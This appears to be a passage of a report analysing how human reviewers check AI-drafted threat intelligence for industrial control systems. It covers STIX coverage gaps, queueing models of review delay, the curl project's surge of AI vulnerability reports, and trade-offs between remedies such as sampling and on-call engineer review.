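Industrial threat reports would be easier to review if they contained more checkable detail. *An Evidence-Driven Analysis of Threat Information Sharing Challenges for Industrial Control Systems* (Hahn, Krief and colleagues, 2025) measured how much is missing. The team, from MITRE, Ben-Gurion University and the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), took 196 short descriptions of malware behaviour from ATT&CK for ICS, covering 22 malware families. They used o3-mini to extract every observable, meaning any trace a defender could look for, and then corrected the results by hand.

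Of the 361 observables, 87 (24%) were specific enough for a detection rule that would raise few false alarms. STIX could fully express 101 of the 361, could only approximate 191, and could not express the other 69. Of the 87 specific observables, 48 lacked full STIX support, leaving 39 (11% of the total) that a defender could both act on and receive in the standard format.

The STIX standard describes files and IP addresses well but industrial control data poorly. Industroyer, the malware behind a blackout in Kyiv in 2016, searched for "ctlSelOn", a data label in the software that supervises substations. The label is distinctive enough to search for, but STIX has no field for such labels, so a sender has to put it in a free-text note or leave it out. Similarly, STIX can record that traffic used port 502, but it has no dedicated field for the Modbus command inside. A reviewer needs that command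 to tell whether an operator screen was reading a tank level or an attacker was stopping a pump.

Vulnerability advisories were little better. The team counted nine about flaws that attackers had exploited, although its table lists only eight. Two included a detection rule, four gave no technical detail, and three gave too little detail to write a rule from. Five of the nine offered no remedy except a patch. A model working from such an advisory can recommend little beyond patching and blocking, which are often the hardest things for a plant to do.

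These figures probably understate the detail in the original reports, because ATT&CK's descriptions condense them. Better reporting would have helped in only some of the cases. A note that a listed IP address served Yahoo users would have prevented much of the trouble at Burlington, but no STIX field would have recorded the contractor's holiday.

The study also documents people correcting a model's work on industrial threat data. Reviewers changed 103 of the 361 items, or 29%. They made 34 more specific to industrial systems and upgraded 27 that the model had rated too vague to use. Without those upgrades, a SOC that trusted the model's ratings would have had about 60 usable observables instead of 87, a loss of almost a third. Nobody counted the errors that the reviewers missed, so the 29% isn't a catch rate. Also, nobody at a plant was waiting to act on the results.

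### The errors that never become cases

Public cases are a poor guide to how often reports are wrong. They leave out wrong drafts that an analyst deletes after phoning the contractor, which nobody outside the utility hears about, and wrong reports that everyone believes.

The Illinois error became public because somebody leaked the report. ICS-CERT said that naming an affected utility was "highly unusual" and that it did so because unconfirmed information was already public. Without the leak, the correction would probably have stayed private too. The state centre's internal review examined how Weiss had obtained the report. The centre's spokeswoman told Zetter that DHS and the other agencies were responsible for investigating how unverified claims got into it. The doubts about Oldsmar reached the press because a former official spoke at a conference.

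News coverage of wrong reports doesn't measure how well reviewers catch them. Suppose that 100 wrong reports reach utilities in a year and five end up in the news. Reviewers could have stopped 90 of the other 95 or only five of them, and the coverage would look the same.

All three cases also involve alarms that overstated the threat. If a reviewer wrongly rejects a true warning, the attack may succeed, and investigators may never learn that a draft had described it. Counts of misleading model-written reports have the same gaps, and it is also often unclear from a published report whether a model wrote the first draft. A utility can keep a better record of its own if it files each rejected draft with the fact that disproved it and has someone recheck a random sample of the drafts it accepted.

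## Timing evidence: what review costs in delay and workload

Every check at a verification gate takes time, including phoning a contractor and rechecking accepted drafts. The delay includes both the time a reviewer spends on a draft and the time the draft waits for the reviewer to open it. Most published figures combine the two or omit the human reviewer. None of the figures below comes from an industrial site, so the queueing arithmetic applies to a plant better than the measured times do.

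### What researchers have timed

Security operations centres (SOCs) mostly record elapsed time. In *From Hype to ROI*, Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the mean time to pick up an alert (from detection until somebody starts on it) and the mean time to analyse it. They found that industry estimates vary widely, rarely measure actual working time and don't break it down by task. For their economic model, they therefore assumed 10 minutes of work for a low-severity alert, 30 for a medium one and 60 for a high one. These values are unmeasured, though senior practitioners considered them representative.

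| Figure | What it covers | What it says about human review |
|---|---|---|
| "Several hours" per incident (Chen and colleagues) | The whole analysis of an incident by Microsoft's analysts | Nothing separate; the figure comes from a survey of the team |
| Median 157 seconds, 95th percentile 194 (Kekatos and colleagues) | CG-CTI's sandbox run and conversion to STIX | Nothing; the clock stops before the analyst starts |
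| 22–26% faster (randomised trial cited by Casoria and colleagues) | Security analysts working with AI | No separate time for checking |
| About 30% lower mean time to resolve (live records cited by Casoria and colleagues) | Elapsed time in working SOCs | Nothing separate; an association, which may have other causes |

The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* also covers two small studies, in which investigation time fell by 37% and report-writing time by 58%. The LANCE experiment is still the closest thing to a timed review of model output. Students in that experiment labelled indicators 43% faster when they could see the model's labels.

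Kekatos and colleagues describe the sandbox run of about 160 seconds as the critical path to a "validated" product. But their design also requires an analyst to validate each report, and they didn't time that step. If it took ten minutes, it would last almost four times as long as the sandbox run. Chen and colleagues don't report how long Microsoft's analysts need to check a draft from the company's agent, so we don't know how much of the several hours the agent saves.

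Counting staff is a poor substitute for measuring how fast they work. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026) reconstructed how fast one organisation worked through its software vulnerabilities, and estimated that capacity fell from about 33 jobs a day in the first 48 weeks to about 14 a day after week 72, while the number of staff stayed near 110. The organisation's own records for the later period averaged 15.4 jobs a day, close to the estimate. A utility that estimates its review capacity by counting analysts could be wrong by a factor of two.

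### Why waits grow faster than the workload

A simple model, purely illustrative, shows how a small change in review time can cause a large change in delay. Reports arrive at random, five an hour on average. One reviewer takes them in order and needs ten minutes each on average, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The reviewer never takes a break, and no report leaves the queue unread. Queueing theorists call this an M/M/1 queue. If λ is the number of reports arriving per hour and μ the number the reviewer could finish per hour, then

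mean time to clear a report = 1 / (μ − λ).

With λ = 5 and μ = 6, the answer is one hour.

| Average review | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait | Average time to clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 42% | 4 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 83% | 50 minutes | 1 hour |
| 11 minutes | 92% | 2 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 12 minutes | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

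One extra minute of review per report more than doubles the delay. A sensible new check, such as opening the source passage for every claim, could easily add that minute. If a SOC adds the check to every draft without freeing time elsewhere, urgent warnings may start arriving too late.

The spread of review times matters as well as their average. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for it:

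average wait = [ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [(1 + c²) / 2] × average review time.

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and c² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their average. In the M/M/1 model c² is 1, which gives the average wait of 50 minutes above. If nine reports in ten take 5 minutes and the tenth takes 55, because someone has to find out what a port does, the average review time is still 10 minutes, but c² rises to 2.25 and the average wait to 81 minutes.

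Bursts of reports lengthen delays further. If 40 reports arrive exactly 12 minutes apart and each takes exactly ten minutes to review, none of them waits. If the same 40 arrive together at the start of a shift, the average report is cleared after nearly three and a half hours, and the last after six hours and 40 minutes. Threat reports tend to arrive together because one advisory leads to news stories, vendor bulletins and feed updates within a day. At a small waterworks, a report that arrives on Friday evening may wait until Monday because nobody works at the weekend.

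### What a long queue does to the checking

Reviewers with a long queue have a reason to check less. Bartolucci and Vivo work out what a rational reviewer would do when every minute spent on one draft delays all the others. After a quick look, the reviewer estimates the chance that the draft is wrong and examines it only if that chance exceeds

π* = θ / (κK).

θ is the cost of delaying the rest of the queue, κ is how quickly checking finds errors, and K is the loss if an error gets through. A longer queue raises θ and with it the threshold. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common and the threshold climbs from 11% to 33%. The reviewer then waves through drafts with almost a one-in-three chance of being wrong, at the very time when more of them are wrong. This is a mathematical result and not an observation of reviewers, though it fits the interviewees who said that hurried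 analysts use a model's suggestions as a shortcut.

The formula also shows why reviewers need to know the plant, especially when the queue is long. A draft that could cut off the control room's view of the plant has a K so large that the reviewer should examine the draft however long the queue is. But an analyst who doesn't know that the pumps use port 502 will give the draft the same K as an ordinary office firewall rule, and may skip it on a busy day.

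AI relieves an overloaded queue only if review and later repairs take less human time than doing the work by hand. Suppose an analyst needs 30 minutes to read an advisory and write a recommendation, and 12 minutes to review a model's version. If one draft in ten passes review with an error that takes three hours to fix, repairs add an average of 18 minutes per draft, which brings the total to 30 minutes and saves no time. If those repairs also required a drive to a remote pumping station, using AI would take longer than working by hand.

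Using AI can lengthen the average wait even when it reduces the work per task. In Bartolucci and Vivo's main example, a task takes 60 minutes by hand and 51 on average with AI, including a 30-minute review and occasional long repairs. By their formula, if a team would be busy half the time working by hand, switching to AI raises its average wait from 33 to 42 minutes. If it would be busy 90% of the time, switching cuts the wait from about five hours to three. The wait is the same either way at 76%. A small utility that handles a few advisories a week is far below that level, so a shorter queue is not much of a reason for it to buy a drafting tool.

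### How accurate reports swamped curl

The clearest documented case of machine-written security reports overwhelming their reviewers comes from curl, a free program for transferring data with billions of installations. The reports described alleged vulnerabilities in curl's code rather than threat intelligence, but the maintainers similarly had to read long, fluent texts and decide whether each was true and whether it mattered.

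At first, the problem was false reports. The maintainers confirmed more than 15% of reports until about 2024 but under 5% in 2025, according to Root.cz's *Vývojáři jsou zahlcení*. In January 2026, seven reports arrived within 16 hours. Some described real bugs but none a vulnerability, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026). The project stopped paying for reports at the end of that month.

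The overload continued after the models improved. By spring the false reports had nearly vanished, and good ones were arriving faster than the maintainers had ever seen. Maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js described the same change, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, also complains in *ignore the slop* (2026) that every report now runs to hundreds of lines and often repeats itself. His slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), put the work at "Hours to days per issue" and note that better reports take longer. This is a maintainer's estimate, not a time log, but it is plausible that better reports take longer, because a reviewer can spot an invented function name in minutes, whereas a technically correct claim needs a full investigation.

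*curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes one burst of reports. Curl had joined a free scanning service run by Anthropic, and on 5 November the service reported 45 vulnerabilities in a single email. The maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and classed three as not bugs at all. The remaining report was completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

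Stenberg released the 45 reports to his colleagues over several days to soften the impact. By 18 November the team had reached an initial verdict on all of them but had not yet dealt with 11 of the 41 real problems. It also had not started on 23 ordinary bugs that came in the same batch.

Only four of the 45 reports described no real problem, so a filter for false claims would have saved the maintainers very little work. They spent most of their effort deciding that accurate reports were unimportant. The scanner shifted the work from finding flaws to judging them, and the same few people had to do the judging.

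Threat intelligence triage can shift work in the same way. In Microsoft's benchmark, GPT-4o accepted 273 of 488 articles, of which 98 were relevant, and Chen and colleagues warn that such low precision may add to analysts' workload. Suppose an analyst can skim an article in one minute and read it properly in ten. Skimming all 488 articles and reading the 99 relevant ones takes about 25 hours. Reading every article GPT-4o accepted takes about 45 hours. Skimming the accepted articles first and reading only the relevant ones takes about 21 hours, so the model saves time only if analysts skim the articles it accepts before reading them in full.

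A stricter filter also has drawbacks. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) points out that a closed alert may get no further review, so a real attack can continue unseen, and that each harmless alert passed to a person adds to the overload.

### Fast attackers and slow plants

Joe Slowik, director of cybersecurity alerting strategy at Dataminr, which sells AI-based alerts, argued on 2 June 2026 that defenders can no longer rely on a purely human process. Infosecurity Magazine quotes him as saying that human-in-the-loop processes "just don't adapt to new adversary timescales". His example was React2Shell, a vulnerability that attackers exploited within hours, but that a SOC without AI might have needed days to compile a report on. He still expects people to make the decisions, with AI's help.

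Slowik's example is about people researching and writing an analysis, which takes much longer than checking one, so it is little help in judging whether a ten-minute review is too slow. Casoria and colleagues cite data from the security vendor CrowdStrike that allow a rough test. The average "breakout time", which is how long intruders take to move from the first computer they enter to another, was 48 minutes in 2024. In the illustrative queue, 45% of reports would still be uncleared after 48 minutes if reviews averaged ten minutes. The share would be 70% if reviews averaged 11 minutes, and less than 1% if they averaged five. Whether human review keeps up therefore depends heavily on how busy the reviewer is. The comparison applies only when an intruder is already inside, and many advisories describe attacks on other organisations weeks earlier.

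Those on the industrial side reply that review adds little delay to changes that already have to wait for testing or a planned outage. An hour of review adds 0.3% to a two-week wait, and adds nothing if the reviewer works during the wait. There appear to be no published figures on what share of a plant's security changes wait this long.

The timing of the review matters even for those changes. If the control engineer opens the draft the day before the maintenance window and finds that it names the wrong controller model, the corrected change may have to wait several weeks for the next window, even though the review takes only an hour. The engineer should look at the draft when someone proposes the change, and again briefly before the work starts.

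The table applies both arguments to the five kinds of action that a draft may propose. The entries are inferences from how plants work.

| Action | What else it waits for | Effect of an hour's review | Which argument fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search logs | Nothing | Delays detection by an hour | Slowik's; a wrong search wastes time but rarely does harm |
| Block traffic at the internet boundary | Usually nothing | Leaves a possible route open for an hour | Slowik's, if attackers are using the route now |
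| Change the firewall between IT and OT | A check of recorded traffic and an agreed time | Small in routine work, serious during an attack | The reply in routine work; neither during an attack |
| Alter a controller | Testing and often a maintenance window | Almost none if done early | The reply |
| Isolate or stop a process | In an emergency, only the decision | May allow damage, but so may a wrong stop | Neither |

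For the last action, and for the inner firewall during an attack, acting too quickly or too slowly can hurt people. Faster drafting doesn't remove the utility's need for someone who can assess the plant within minutes.

### Four remedies and the errors they let through

Managers can protect reviewers by limiting what reaches them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, caps total review time. The cap limits reviewers' workload, but the backlog can still grow without limit unless someone also restricts incoming reports. A utility can merge duplicate reports and drop poor feeds, but it may then lose the one report that mentions its controllers.

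We can compare other remedies using the same worked case, in which an analyst reviews all 100 drafts and stops 14 of the 20 wrong ones. Suppose 70 drafts propose nothing riskier than a log search, and the analyst catches 11 of their 12 errors. The other 30 propose a change to equipment or firewalls, and the analyst catches three of their eight errors, missing the five about the plant. As before, drafts arrive at five an hour and each takes ten minutes to review.

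| Remedy | Average time to clear | Wrong drafts that pass, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Review everything in order | 60 minutes | 6 |
| Review proposed changes first | 21 minutes for changes, 77 for the rest | 6 |
| Review all changes but only one in five of the rest | 16 minutes for the drafts reviewed | About 15 |
| Apply a temporary block at the internet boundary, then review | Protection at once; 60 minutes for the verdict | 6, and wrong blocks are live until the verdict |
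| Analyst reviews everything; on-call engineer also reviews changes | 60 minutes, plus the engineer's time for changes | 2, if the engineer catches four of the five plant errors |

Sorting drafts by consequence adds no errors as long as the sorting is right. The total workload stays the same, so reviewing high-risk changes sooner makes low-risk drafts wait longer. A draft that wrongly calls an urgent advisory irrelevant may be sorted as low-risk, which delays its review. Fixed rules based on the proposed action are safer for sorting than the model's own estimate of risk, since a model that misjudges a firewall rule will probably misjudge its danger too. Urgency also needs to be assessed separately from consequence, because a controller update with a maintenance window two weeks away needs a careful check but not an immediate one.

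Sampling saves the most time but lets through the most errors, about nine more per 100 drafts than full review. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes a system designed to make the same trade-off. When reviewers run out of capacity, the system sends them fewer cases and allows more misclassification. For threat reports, the extra errors are acceptable only if they are limited to wasted searches and similar slips. Random sampling is good at exposing repeated mistakes. If the model makes the same visible error in ten drafts, a one-in-five sample will include at least one of them 89% of the time, but it will miss an error that occurs in only one draft 80% of the time.

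A holding measure is a temporary step taken before the review to allow time for it. For port 502, the utility could block the port on the internet-facing firewall for four hours and leave the inner firewall alone while an engineer looks at the traffic. Every wrong block then stays in effect during the review, even if the reviewer later catches it. If a vendor uses the blocked route to maintain a pump, an hour may be too long, so engineers should agree in advance which blocks the SOC may apply. The utility also has to decide whether to keep the block if nobody has reviewed the draft after four hours. Lifting it may let an attacker in, but keeping it would create a permanent rule that nobody has checked.

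On-call engineers prevent the most missed errors, but their time is the scarcest. If the analyst consults the engineer on only half of the proposed changes, and those contain half of the plant errors, about four wrong drafts pass instead of two. At night, an engineer without the network diagram or recent traffic may do no better than the analyst. Describing the important connections in advance would reduce the number of calls.

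Casoria and colleagues offer a way to test whether a time-saving remedy is worth the errors it misses. In their model, the savings cover the cost of missed errors only if the error rate is no higher than the net saving divided by the average cost of one miss. Suppose that sampling saves a utility $400 a day. If each missed error wastes an hour of an analyst's time at $80, the utility can afford five a day. If each one cuts the control room off from the pumps and costs $100,000, the utility can afford one every 250 days. Sampling could therefore be worthwhile for log searches but not for changes to the inner firewall. This calculation leaves out injuries and unsafe water, which a utility shouldn't trade against an analyst's time.
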